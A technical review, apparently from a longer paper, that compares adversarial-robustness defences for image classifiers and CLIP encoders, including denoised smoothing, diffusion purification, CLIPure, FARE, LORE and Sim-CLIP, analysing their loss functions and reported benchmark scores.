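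A mathematical guarantee avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone finding the best attack. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, compared two losses for a denoiser in this way. Their method adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, denoises and classifies each copy, and takes a majority vote. If the winning category has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below R can change the result:

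$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R increases as the classifier labels the denoised copies more consistently.

One loss was the squared pixel error between the denoised and clean images. The other, called the stability loss, penalised the denoiser when the classifier's output for the denoised image disagreed with its label for the clean one. On CIFAR-10, denoisers trained from scratch with the stability loss had higher certified accuracy, the share of images with a correct and guaranteed label, than those trained with the pixel loss alone or with the pixel loss first and the stability loss later. With full access to the classifier, the method certified 56% of the images at a radius of R = 0.25, against 7% without a denoiser. This radius is equivalent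 to changing every pixel value by just over 1/255.

This result supports a loss based on the classifier's response even when robustness is the measure, but it is narrower than the comparison by Liao and colleagues. The stability loss uses only the predicted category, so the result doesn't show whether matching a whole embedding has the same advantage. Salman and colleagues also lacked the computing power to train with the stability loss from scratch on ImageNet.

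### Cleaning pixels with diffusion models

Most recent work on cleaning images, usually called purification, uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. DiffPure, the best-known method, mixes the input with random noise and then has the model remove it:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,n$$

The value α_t sets how much of the image remains, and n is Gaussian noise. The noise should mask the perturbation but leave the content recognisable. The model learns to predict n from x_t, with squared error at every pixel as its loss. DiffPure therefore relies on a pixel-level objective, although its training uses neither adversarial images nor the classifier.

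DiffPure is much less robust under stronger attacks than early results suggested. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 90.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 71.3% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Early evaluations approximated the gradients an attacker needs, because computing them through dozens of denoising steps takes a great deal of memory. Under a better attack at the same budget, *ADBM* (2024) reports robust accuracy of 42.2% with 100 noising steps and 49.0% with 150. Clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.9%, because the extra noise removed information the classifier needed as well as more of the perturbation. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a similar re-estimate of 45.8% robust accuracy.

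Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, in *DiffBreak* (2025), found further errors in the gradient calculations behind such estimates. With these corrected, robust accuracy fell below 17.2%, partly because the scoring was also stricter. Purification is random and an attacker can submit the same image again, so they tested several purified copies of each adversarial image instead of one.

They also dispute the defence's premise that a diffusion model pulls any input back towards natural images. The model is itself a neural network, and an attacker with accurate gradients can steer it into generating an image that the classifier gets wrong. A majority vote over several purified copies helped, but smooth perturbations spread over many neighbouring pixels still reduced accuracy to about 0%. *TARO* (2026) reports that the same attack reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The attack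 limits its perturbations by visual similarity rather than by the change to each pixel, so these results aren't directly comparable with scores at 8/255.

According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), diffusion purifiers rarely recover the original input and more often smooth the perturbation or redirect it. They resemble the logit-guided denoiser in this respect.

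Simpler pixel operations have the same weakness against informed attackers. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that view web pages as images. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against attackers who didn't know about the defence and 8.3% against those who did, on a sample of 60 pages.

### Cleaning CLIP's embeddings

CLIPure corrects the embedding that CLIP produces from an image, without changing the pixels. Zhang and colleagues developed two versions. CLIPure-Cos moves the embedding to increase its cosine similarity to the text "a photo of a.", which names no object. CLIPure-Diff moves the embedding towards more typical values, using a component of the image generator DALL-E 2, a diffusion model trained on CLIP embeddings.

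They supported this approach partly with theory, deriving a measure of purification risk that is lower when clean and adversarial inputs are easier to tell apart. On 512 ImageNet images, the two groups differed by several orders of magnitude more in CLIP's embedding space than in pixel space. However, they had made the adversarial images by attacking CLIP without the purifier, so this separation may not hold under an attack designed to avoid it.

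The first results favoured embeddings by a wide margin. On ImageNet, under AutoAttack at 4/255, CLIPure-Cos had 76.3% clean and 72.6% robust accuracy and CLIPure-Diff had 73.1% and 65.0%, compared with 71.2% and 44.4% for DiffPure. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of CLIP defences, presents CLIPure as a shift "from Pixels to Semantics".

Zhang and colleagues have since added a correction explaining that a software setting had stopped the attacker's gradients from passing through the purification steps, so AutoAttack relied on misleading gradients. They tested both versions again with Square Attack, which uses the model's scores instead of gradients. At 8/255, CLIPure-Cos averaged 3.6% robust accuracy over 13 datasets, the same as CLIP without a defence. CLIPure-Diff averaged about 59%, with a clean accuracy of 71.1% against 73.5% for plain CLIP. But its robust accuracy fell to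 0.1% under BPDA, an attack that runs the real purifier and replaces it with a simpler function only when calculating gradients.

The correction also explains how CLIPure-Cos kept such high clean accuracy. Each update is very large and perpendicular to the current embedding, so the embedding swings back and forth and ends up close to its original direction after ten steps. CLIP classifies using only that direction, so the method preserved the meaning of clean images by leaving their embeddings almost unchanged.

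The new results also show FARE and TeCoA at under 5%, but those figures look unreliable. FARE's clean accuracy is listed there as 73.5%, the same as TeCoA's and almost equal to plain CLIP's, while an earlier table in the same paper gives 61.1%.

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) corrects CLIP's embeddings by a different method. It embeds each image along with one flipped and four rotated copies, then measures how the embedding shifts between the original and each copy. The shifts tend to point the same way for adversarial images and to scatter for clean ones. If the shifts agree closely enough, the method corrects the embedding in the direction of their average.

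The defence's average clean accuracy over 13 datasets was 60.2%, against 62.6% for plain CLIP. Under ten steps of projected gradient descent at 4/255, its accuracy rose to 80.9%. Su and Balogh attribute this rise to the attack, which maximises the loss on the true label. This pushes the embedding directly away from the correct category, so the direction of the push reveals that category. When they instead used an attack aimed at a chosen wrong label, average accuracy on six datasets dropped from 81.4% to 35.4%.

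They then designed attacks with full knowledge of the correction. Across six datasets, two of them also in the previous test, the stronger attack cut average accuracy from 76.7% to 7.2%. An adversarially trained encoder has no separate correction step, so ordinary gradient attacks already test the whole system. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, FARE kept 32.4% accuracy at the same budget, on a partly different set of datasets.

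## Matching the original embedding by squared distance

The feature-guided denoiser learned to restore a classifier's response to the clean image. FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) applies the same idea to the encoder itself. Schlarmann and colleagues designed it to produce a direct replacement for CLIP's image encoder, so the new encoder's output must stay close to the vectors that already work with existing language models and text embeddings.

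### The training procedure

Training starts with two identical copies of CLIP's image encoder. The reference encoder, φ_ref, stays frozen, and training updates only the other copy, φ. Each image x goes through three steps:

1. Run the clean image through the reference encoder. The output, φ_ref(x), is the target.
2. Use projected gradient descent to find a perturbed image z, within the budget, that moves the trained encoder's output as far as possible from the target.
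3. Update the trained encoder's weights to bring its output for z closer to the target.

The loss is the squared distance at the end of the second step:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \| \phi(z) - \phi_{\text{ref}}(x) \|_2^2$$

For the first batch, the search can't start at the clean image. The two encoders are still identical, so the squared distance and its gradient are both zero there, and the search has no direction to move in. Starting from a random point within the perturbation budget avoids this.

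None of these steps runs the clean image through the trained encoder, but the loss still limits how far the encoder's output for that image can drift from the reference. The clean image is within the budget, so the true maximum is never smaller than the distance between the two encoders' outputs for it. If the loss reached zero, the trained encoder would match the reference on both clean and perturbed images.

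Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet photographs without labels for two epochs, with perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The attack took ten steps of 1/255 per image, enough to move a pixel value across the full range allowed by even the larger budget. They estimate that the training used about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training. A simple count supports this estimate. Two epochs over 1.28 million images, with eleven passes per image (ten for the attack and one for the update), make about 28 million passes, compared with 12.8 billion images processed in CLIP's training.

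FARE can train on any collection of images, but Schlarmann and colleagues chose ImageNet to allow a fair comparison with TeCoA, which needs its labels. The choice matters because training enforces the match only on the images it uses. This may be one reason the encoder trained at 2/255 lost less than a point of clean accuracy on ImageNet but six points on average on the other 13 datasets.

They also measured how closely the finished encoders matched the reference on 500 ImageNet images outside the training set, using a 100-step attack at 4/255. The table gives the average squared distance from the original embedding of the clean image.

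| Encoder | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

Training at 4/255 removed about 91% of the squared distance that the attack caused in the original encoder. In exchange, the embeddings of clean images moved away from their original positions, and they moved further with the larger budget. For the encoder trained at 4/255, the distance on clean images is more than half of the distance under attack, so much of the remaining mismatch is there before anyone attacks. (TeCoA, whose loss doesn't involve the original embedding, had a distance of 292.7 on clean images at the same training budget.)

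### From embedding distance to text matching

Zero-shot classification depends on the angles between image and text embeddings, while FARE controls the distance between two image embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues connect the two in a theorem. For any image x and text t:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{ref}}(x), \psi(t))\big| \le \frac{2\,\|\phi(x) - \phi_{\text{ref}}(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|\phi(x)\|_2,\ \|\phi_{\text{ref}}(x)\|_2\big)}$$

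If the distance between the new and old image embeddings is small relative to their lengths, the new embedding's similarity to every text is close to the old embedding's. To prove this, let u and v be the two image embeddings.

1. Each cosine is the inner product of the text embedding and an image embedding, both scaled to length 1. The two cosines therefore differ by at most the distance between the scaled vectors u/‖u‖ and v/‖v‖.
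2. By the triangle inequality, this distance is at most (‖u − v‖ + |‖u‖ − ‖v‖|)/‖u‖. The first term comes from the gap between the vectors and the second from their different lengths.
3. The lengths of two vectors can't differ by more than the distance between them, so the bound is at most 2‖u − v‖/‖u‖. Swapping u and v gives the same bound with ‖v‖ underneath, and the theorem takes the smaller of the two.

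Suppose the original embedding has length 10, the new one is at most that long, and the distance between them is 2. The bound is then 2 × 2/10 = 0.4. A length of 10 is realistic for ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP's image encoder. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) gives statistics for the encoder's embeddings of COCO images that imply a typical length of about 10.4.

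A change of 0.4 would be very large. *CLIPScore* (2021), a method for rating captions by their similarity to the image, multiplies the cosines from this encoder by 2.5 to spread them between about zero and one, and reports no negative cosines in its four test collections. Most values must therefore lie between 0 and 0.4, so the bound would allow almost any similarity to turn into any other.

Classification needs an even tighter bound, because the winning text could lose similarity while the runner-up gains it. The theorem guarantees that the label stays the same only if its lead is more than twice the bound. For a lead of 0.05, with embeddings of length 10, the distance would have to be below 0.125. The FARE encoder trained at 4/255 had an average squared distance of 47.6 on clean images, or a distance of about 6.9. The embeddings of this larger encoder, a ViT-L/14, would need a length of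 about 550 for the guarantee to hold with the same lead.

The bound is loose for two reasons. First, the proof counts the distance once for direction and again for length, although both can't reach their maximum together. In the example, the similarity can change by at most 0.20, half of what the theorem gives. Second, the bound must hold even for the worst possible text, whose embedding lies exactly along the direction in which the image embedding moved. If the image embedding moved by 2 in a random direction among 512 dimensions, its similarity to any particular text would typically change by only about 0.009. Drift caused by training isn't random, but this shows how an encoder can keep most of its accuracy at distances where the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem establishes that training minimizes the right quantity, but only experiments can show how much meaning the embeddings retain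 at the distances FARE reaches.

### What the loss rewards

The clean image enters FARE's loss only through the original encoder's output, and pixel differences appear only in the perturbation budget. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a later paper on making CLIP robust, writes the objective in the same way, with the original encoder's output for the clean image as the target.

As with JEPAs, the target need not contain every visible detail. FARE trains the encoder to preserve whatever the reference encoder represents, whether low-level or semantic. If the reference encoder ignores the grain of a wooden table, for example, the trained encoder gets a lower loss by ignoring it too. The loss can't add anything that the reference lacks, and the target includes CLIP's weaknesses, such as its difficulty counting objects.

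The loss does not depend on CLIP's link to text either. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) applied it to DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. With the classification layer held fixed, a DINOv2 encoder trained at 4/255 still classified 78.3% of clean ImageNet images correctly.

Squared distance has a bias of its own when an attack prevents the encoder from matching every part of the target embedding. Suppose the embedding has two directions. One separates indoor from outdoor scenes, with values of +3 and −3, and the other separates cats from dogs, with values of +1 and −1. An attacker can shift the output by up to 2 in each direction. For each direction, the encoder can either keep the feature or output the average, zero, for every image.

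| Direction | Squared error if kept | Squared error if dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 4 | 9 |
| Cat or dog | 4 | 1 |

The encoder with the lowest loss keeps the first direction and drops the second, so a cat-dog classifier built on it does no better than chance. Both directions are semantic, so this loss can remove semantic information without favouring pixel detail. Whether the encoder keeps a feature depends on how much that feature varies in the embedding compared with how far an attacker can shift it. If the cat-dog values were +3 and −3, the encoder would keep both directions.

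This differs from the autoencoder with a short code, which had to drop something even without an attacker. A FARE encoder begins as an exact copy of the reference, with enough capacity to reproduce every direction. Only the attack creates a reason to drop any of them, and if the attacker in the example could shift the output by less than 1, both would survive. (A real encoder has a further option that the example leaves out, which is to learn a version of the feature that is harder to shift.)

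CLIP's embeddings vary unevenly. Levi and Gilboa examined the 512 numbers in ViT-B/32's output, before scaling to length 1, for the COCO validation images. Their total variance was about 57.8, an average of about 0.11 each, but a few numbers varied far more than the rest, and many were correlated. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) cites several other analyses that also found an uneven spread across directions. Squared distance therefore gives some features much more weight than others.

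It is harder to say whether those are the features that later tasks need. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, which encourages its embeddings to vary along features that distinguish captions. That would make the heavily weighted directions mostly semantic. But a task such as reading a shop sign may depend on features that rarely matter for matching captions, and these could have low variance. Levi and Gilboa measured how much each feature varies but did not test which tasks use it. The formula for squared embedding distance doesn't by itself imply that it favours low-level detail. That claim would need evidence that low-level features dominate the variance of CLIP's embeddings.

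### Squared or absolute differences

Schlarmann and colleagues chose squared distance because it is closely related to cosine similarity and also preserves the length of the embedding, which vision-language models use. Sim-CLIP uses a loss based only on angle, which does not constrain the length.

To test whether the squaring matters, they trained a second ViT-B/32 encoder with the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute differences between the two embeddings. A single difference of 10 counts as much as a hundred differences of 1 when squared, but only as much as ten of them under the ℓ1 norm. Both encoders have a training budget of 4/255.

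| Loss | ImageNet, clean (%) | ImageNet, 4/255 (%) | 13 other datasets, clean (%) | 13 other datasets, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 51.1 | 14.8 | 48.6 | 21.9 |
| ℓ1 norm | 51.2 | 15.1 | 48.6 | 21.9 |

The original ViT-B/32 encoder averaged 64.1% on the 13 datasets, so both versions lost 15.5 points of clean accuracy. Changing the learning rate had a much larger effect than changing the loss. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001 lowered average clean accuracy from 48.6% to 44.4% and raised ImageNet accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2%.

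This is good evidence that squaring the differences doesn't cause the encoder's loss of clean accuracy. Embedding matching in general could still be the cause, because absolute differences also give more weight to features that vary more. In the two-direction example, the ℓ1 error for indoor-outdoor is 2 if kept and 3 if dropped, and the error for cat-dog is 2 if kept and 1 if dropped, so the lower-error choice is still to keep indoor-outdoor and drop cat-dog. The comparison also covers only classification, so it could have missed a difference in captioning or reading text.

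### Class token and patch tokens

CLIP's larger image encoders are vision transformers that process a vector for each image patch and an extra vector called the class token. The class token collects information from all the patches, and its final output is the embedding that zero-shot classification uses. FARE's loss compares only this embedding, not the patch vectors that LLaVA takes from the second-to-last layer.

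The loss gives the patch vectors some protection, because the last layer computes the class token partly from them, and a perturbation that distorts them badly will usually raise the loss. But the class token condenses hundreds of vectors into one, so many different sets of patch vectors can produce the same class token and therefore the same loss. With a photo of a street with shops, for instance, training could let the patch vectors lose the detail needed to read a sign without any penalty, as long as the class token still matched the original.

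Schlarmann and colleagues report that, in early experiments, matching the class token alone was enough for good results with vision-language models. Matching all the tokens took more memory and computing time and brought no improvement. They give no scores for this comparison, so it is unclear whether they tested tasks that rely on local detail, such as TextVQA. A FARE encoder's weakness on such a task could come partly from token vectors that the loss never compared, so it would be weak evidence about squared distance as a measure.

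### Limiting the drift on clean images

Later methods have built on FARE's loss without replacing it. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains one encoder with FARE's squared distance and another with TeCoA's text-based loss, and aligns their embeddings during training. LORE keeps a single encoder and adds a limit on how far its output for a clean image may move:

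$$\| \phi(x) - \phi_{\text{ref}}(x) \|_2^2 \le \rho\, \| \phi_{\text{ref}}(x) \|_2^2$$

The constant ρ sets the permitted drift relative to the length of the original embedding, and was usually 0.1. A small second network sets the strength of the penalty for each image, raising it where the drift exceeds the limit. At ρ = 0.1, the cosine bound 2√ρ is about 0.63, so the formal guarantee is again too loose to be useful.

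Khodabandeh and colleagues added the limit because clean accuracy fell sharply early in training with FARE's loss alone, especially at budgets of 8/255 and 10/255. At the start, the original encoder's measured squared distance is zero on clean images and around 900 under attack, so the first updates respond almost entirely to attacked images, which may explain the drop. The loss constrains the clean output only indirectly, through the worst-case distance.

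With ViT-B/32 and a training budget of 4/255, the limit raised average clean accuracy on the same 13 datasets from 44.7% to 50.2%, and accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 18.2% to 22.5%. LORE measures both the loss and the limit by squared distance, so the encoder preserved more usable content when training also applied this measure to clean images. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that squared embedding distance discards meaning.

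However, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. Schlarmann and colleagues reported 48.6% clean and 21.9% robust accuracy for their own FARE encoder with the same architecture and training budget, well above the FARE scores in *LORE*. Compared with those scores, LORE's advantage shrinks to 1.6 points on clean images and 0.6 under attack. LORE also updates the encoder five times for each batch of attacked images, which may explain some of the difference.

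The gap was far wider at 8/255, twice the largest budget that Schlarmann and colleagues used. A ViT-B/16 encoder trained at that budget on 100 ImageNet categories classified 26.5% of clean images correctly with FARE's loss alone and 70.5% with the limit added. Its accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 2.3% without the limit and 17.8% with it. The encoder trained without the limit did so badly on both measures that it probably failed to train properly, so its low clean accuracy can't be attributed to losing meaning in exchange for robustness.

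## Matching by angle, and the charge that squared distance is pixel-level

Sim-CLIP, which Hossain and Imteaj first published a few months after FARE, keeps most of FARE's plan. It fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder for two epochs on ImageNet photographs, and the fine-tuned encoder goes into existing vision-language models without retraining them. Its main change is to compare embeddings by angle instead of squared distance, which Hossain and Imteaj believe preserves meaning better. But Sim-CLIP also changes the target the encoder has to match, and perhaps the attack used in training, so a difference in scores between the two methods doesn't show which change caused it.

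### How Sim-CLIP trains the encoder

Each image goes through three steps:

1. Use ten steps of projected gradient descent to make a perturbed copy.
2. Run the clean and perturbed images through the same encoder to get two embeddings, R_c and R_p. (Two branches that share their weights in this way form a "Siamese" network.)
3. Update the weights to reduce the angle between the two embeddings.

The loss for a pair is the negative cosine similarity, which reaches its minimum of −1 when both embeddings point the same way:

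$$L_{\cos}(R_p, R_c) = -\frac{R_p \cdot R_c}{\|R_p\|_2\,\|R_c\|_2}$$

Like the JEPA losses, this one allows collapse, because giving every image the same embedding also reaches the minimum. Pushing different images apart prevents this but takes large batches, and other methods keep a slowly updated second copy of the network. Hossain and Imteaj wanted to avoid both costs, so they used stop-gradient (sg), an operation that makes training treat a value as a constant:

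$$L_{\text{Sim-CLIP}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(L_{\cos}\big(R_p, \text{sg}(R_c)\big) + L_{\cos}\big(R_c, \text{sg}(R_p)\big)\Big)$$

The first term pulls the perturbed embedding towards the clean one, and the second pulls the clean embedding towards the perturbed one.

As written, this formula can't prevent collapse. The gradient of the plain cosine loss has two parts, one that passes through R_p and one that passes through R_c. Each term of the symmetric loss keeps one part and blocks the other, so together they restore the full gradient, multiplied by one half:

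$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{Sim-CLIP}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\cos}(R_p, R_c)$$

The weights move in the same direction as they would without stop-gradient. The halving of the gradient makes little difference, because Hossain and Imteaj used the optimiser AdamW, which divides each step by the gradient's typical size.

They took the idea from Chen and He's SimSiam (2021), which learns from unlabelled images. SimSiam passes one of the two embeddings through a small extra network, so its two terms don't add up to the plain gradient. The Sim-CLIP formula has no such network. Hossain and Imteaj report that stop-gradient proved valuable in an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes. If that is right, their code probably contains something the formula leaves out.

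### A target that moves

FARE's target is frozen. In Sim-CLIP, both embeddings come from the encoder in training, so the target changes with every update. Hossain and Imteaj obscure this difference when they describe FARE, because they write its loss as:

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \| \phi(z) - \phi(x) \|_2^2$$

The second embedding should be φ_ref(x), from the original CLIP encoder. The mistake wouldn't affect the published scores if they tested FARE encoders that Schlarmann and colleagues had already trained. But it makes the two methods appear to differ only in how they measure distance.

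A small example shows how much the target matters. If an image's embedding has length 1 and lies 30° from the average direction of all embeddings, and an attack can turn it 10° towards that average, Sim-CLIP's loss is 0.015 above its minimum and FARE's loss is 0.030. If training then halves every angle, the image lies 15° from the average and the attack can turn it only 5°. Sim-CLIP's loss falls to 0.004 above its minimum, although the images have become harder to tell apart. FARE's loss rises to 0.121, because the attacked embedding is now 20° from its fixed target.

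Rotating every embedding in the same way also leaves Sim-CLIP's loss unchanged, because the angle between each clean image and its perturbed copy stays the same. But the rotated embeddings would no longer line up with CLIP's text embeddings. This evidently hasn't happened to any great extent, since Sim-CLIP encoders can still classify images with the original text encoder. The encoder probably stays close to CLIP because training is short and starts from CLIP's weights.

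There are four ways to combine the two choices:

| Source of the target | Squared distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP encoder | FARE: holds both direction and length in place | Holds direction in place but leaves length free |
| Encoder in training | Allows rotation and collapse | Sim-CLIP: allows rotation, collapse and changes in length |

FARE and Sim-CLIP differ on both dimensions of this table. If Sim-CLIP preserves more meaning than FARE, the reason might be the angle or the freedom to move away from CLIP's original embeddings. If it preserves less, the moving target is an obvious possible cause.

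### Which loss guides the attack

Hossain and Imteaj describe their training as unsupervised and say they discard ImageNet's labels. But their formula for the training attack includes the image's true label and uses cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. An attack like this needs both labels and a way to turn embeddings into category scores, such as the text embeddings of class names that TeCoA uses.

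The released materials don't settle the matter. On the project's web page, Hossain and Imteaj mention gradient-based attacks but don't name a loss. The encoder's model card on Hugging Face has no training details.

The attack's objective affects which perturbations the encoder learns to resist. An attack on the classification loss searches for perturbations that change the ImageNet category. FARE's attack searches for the ones that move the embedding furthest, whether or not the category changes. For instance, a perturbation might make the writing on a shop front unreadable while the picture still looks like a shop. FARE's attack could find this perturbation if it moved the embedding far enough, but an attack on the classification loss would be unlikely to find it.

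A label-based attack would also give the inner and outer parts of the min-max problem different losses. Training would then reduce the angle caused by perturbations that weren't chosen to make it large. The method would also no longer be unsupervised, because category labels would influence which perturbations it trains on.

### What squared distance adds to angle

Squared distance and angle are closely related. For a trained embedding u and a target v:

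$$\|u - v\|_2^2 = \big(\|u\|_2 - \|v\|_2\big)^2 + 2\,\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2\,\big(1 - \cos(u, v)\big)$$

This follows from expanding the left side as ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖u‖‖v‖cos(u, v), then adding and subtracting 2‖u‖‖v‖. The first term on the right measures the difference in length, and the second measures the difference in direction, multiplied by the two lengths.

Suppose the target has length 10, and compare two embeddings that miss it in different ways.

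| Embedding | Length term | Angle term | Squared distance | Cosine loss above its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, length 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Cosine of 0.98, length 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.02 |

Squared distance penalises the two embeddings equally, while the cosine loss does not penalise the first. Zero-shot classification also ignores length, so it would give the first embedding the same label as the target. FARE therefore trains the encoder partly to match length, which zero-shot classification never uses.

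The identity also implies that errors in direction count for more when embeddings are long. An angle that adds 4 to the squared distance between two vectors of length 10 adds 16 when both have length 20. And if an attack makes an error in direction unavoidable, a shorter embedding lowers the loss. With a cosine of 0.8 and a target of length 10, an embedding of length 10 has a squared distance of 40, while one of length 8 has 36. FARE's loss therefore doesn't perfectly preserve embedding length under attack.

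The case for keeping the length term is that vision-language models receive embeddings without scaling them to a standard length. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that a loss based on cosine similarity wouldn't change if training multiplied each image's embedding by a different factor. A language model connected to the original encoder might then receive vectors much longer or shorter than those it learned to use. They raised this problem about TeCoA, but Sim-CLIP's loss has the same property.

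This argument is weaker in practice than it first appears. FARE's loss compares only the class token, so it doesn't directly control the length of the patch vectors, and Schlarmann and colleagues don't report how much a cosine loss changes the length of either kind of vector. They also note that retraining the connector between the encoder and the language model could solve the problem, which would make it a compatibility failure, not a loss of meaning.

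### The argument from high dimensions

Hossain and Imteaj make two charges against squared distance. The first is that it works poorly in high-dimensional spaces. The volume of a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so data points become sparse and the distances between them become nearly uniform. Hossain and Imteaj conclude that squared distance is poor at capturing relationships between data points.

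The effect is real, and simple to calculate for random vectors. If two vectors each have D independent, normally distributed entries with a variance of 1, their squared distance is 2D on average, with a standard deviation of √(8D). The spread relative to the average is:

$$\frac{\sqrt{8D}}{2D} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{D}}$$

In two dimensions this is 100%, so some pairs are very close and others far apart. In 512 dimensions, the size of the smaller CLIP encoder's embedding, it is about 6%, so the nearest neighbour among such vectors would be hardly closer than the rest.

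FARE, though, compares each output with a single known target rather than searching for neighbours, and the gradient of the squared distance points directly away from that target in any number of dimensions. The relevant distances also don't look uniform. Under the same attack, the squared distance from the target was 11 times as large for the original CLIP encoder as for the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. CLIP's embeddings also have correlated entries with very unequal variances, so they don't behave like random vectors with 512 independent entries.

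Switching to angles wouldn't help anyway. For vectors of length 1, the identity reduces to:

$$\|u - v\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

If the squared distances between such vectors are nearly equal, so are their cosines. Almost all pairs of random vectors in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines that typically differ from zero by about 0.04.

To support this charge, the third version of the Sim-CLIP paper (April 2026) cites *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (2001), in which Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim found that the ℓ1 norm distinguishes near points from far ones better than Euclidean distance does in high dimensions. But when Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the squared distance in FARE with the ℓ1 norm, average clean accuracy didn't change. If Euclidean distance's weakness in high dimensions were limiting FARE, the replacement should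 have improved it.

### The argument about pixels

The second charge, from Hossain and Imteaj, is that minimising the squared distance "operates at the pixel level" and so neglects semantic content. But FARE's loss compares embeddings, not pixels.

Their own account of Sim-CLIP also undermines the charge. They state that minimising negative cosine similarity is equivalent to minimising mean squared error between embeddings scaled to length 1, which is the same identity as above. Sim-CLIP's loss is therefore a squared distance too, apart from the scaling. If squaring the difference between two embeddings made a loss pixel-level, Sim-CLIP's loss would also be pixel-level.

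To support this charge, the third version cites *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). Zhang, Isola and colleagues showed people an image patch and two distorted copies of it, and asked which copy looked more like the original. Distances between the internal features of deep networks agreed with people's answers much better than distances between pixels did.

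This is good evidence against pixel-level losses, but it supports comparing embeddings, as both FARE and Sim-CLIP do. The successful measure was itself a squared Euclidean distance, calculated on feature vectors scaled to length 1. The scaling removes differences in length, so the study can't show whether a loss should include length.

A narrower version of the charge might still be true. FARE's loss has a length term that Sim-CLIP's lacks. If the length of an embedding mostly reflected something like contrast or sharpness, FARE would be preserving low-level information and, as a result, preserving direction somewhat less well. Testing this would require measuring what the length of a CLIP embedding encodes. Hossain and Imteaj don't measure this and argue instead from the general properties of squared distance.

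One of their examples is evidence against the charge. For an attacked photograph of a hospital patient, the caption from the FARE encoder left out the patient's mask and the colour of the bed, while Sim-CLIP's caption included both. If FARE's loss favoured low-level features, its encoder should, if anything, have kept the colour. A single picture proves little, but these omissions are better explained by a general loss of detail than by a preference for colours over objects.

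### Conflicting scores on clean images

If matching by angle preserves meaning better than squared distance does, Sim-CLIP should do better on clean images. Hossain and Imteaj report that it does, but Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in an independent test in *Robust-LLaVA*. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's caption scores (CIDEr) on clean COCO images, with robust encoders trained at 4/255.

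| Tested by | Original CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 115.5 | 102.4 | not tested |
| Hossain and Imteaj | 121.9 | 119.4 | 122.3 |
| Malik and colleagues | 126.5 | 117.3 | 106.8 |

The scores for the original encoder differ by up to 11 points between papers, so only comparisons within a row are safe. FARE lost 13.1 points relative to the original encoder in the first row, 2.5 in the second and 9.2 in the third. Sim-CLIP gained 0.4 points in its own paper and lost 19.7 in the independent test. Different image samples could explain some of the variation between papers, but they are unlikely to reverse a gap of more than 10 points. Malik and colleagues used 500 images per dataset, while the other two teams used all available images for clean scores.

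Hossain and Imteaj's clean scores are also surprising. With LLaVA, their Sim-CLIP encoder trained at 4/255 matches or beats the original CLIP encoder on all four datasets they used, yet they write that the original does better on clean images. A robust encoder can occasionally beat the original, and in tests by Malik and colleagues both FARE and Sim-CLIP did so on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. But if Sim-CLIP kept or improved performance on every task, it would have avoided the loss of clean performance that adversarial training usually causes, and the independent results don't support that.

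Malik and colleagues tested both encoders on six datasets. Flickr30k, like COCO, tests captions. OKVQA contains questions that also require outside knowledge.

| Dataset | FARE, clean | Sim-CLIP, clean | FARE, 4/255 | Sim-CLIP, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 117.3 | 106.8 | 35.1 | 34.6 |
| Flickr30k | 68.1 | 64.5 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| TextVQA | 33.4 | 24.9 | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| VQAv2 | 66.6 | 65.1 | 28.9 | 31.9 |
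| VizWiz | 42.6 | 42.5 | 18.0 | 21.8 |
| OKVQA | 54.2 | 53.0 | 19.1 | 21.5 |

FARE has a higher clean score than Sim-CLIP on every dataset. The gap is tiny on the three general question-answering datasets but large on COCO captioning and TextVQA. Relative to its score, Sim-CLIP falls furthest behind on TextVQA, which requires reading text and on which the original CLIP encoder scored 44.1. FARE also does better on POPE, which tests whether a model reports absent objects, with an average F1 of 77.7 against 74.3.

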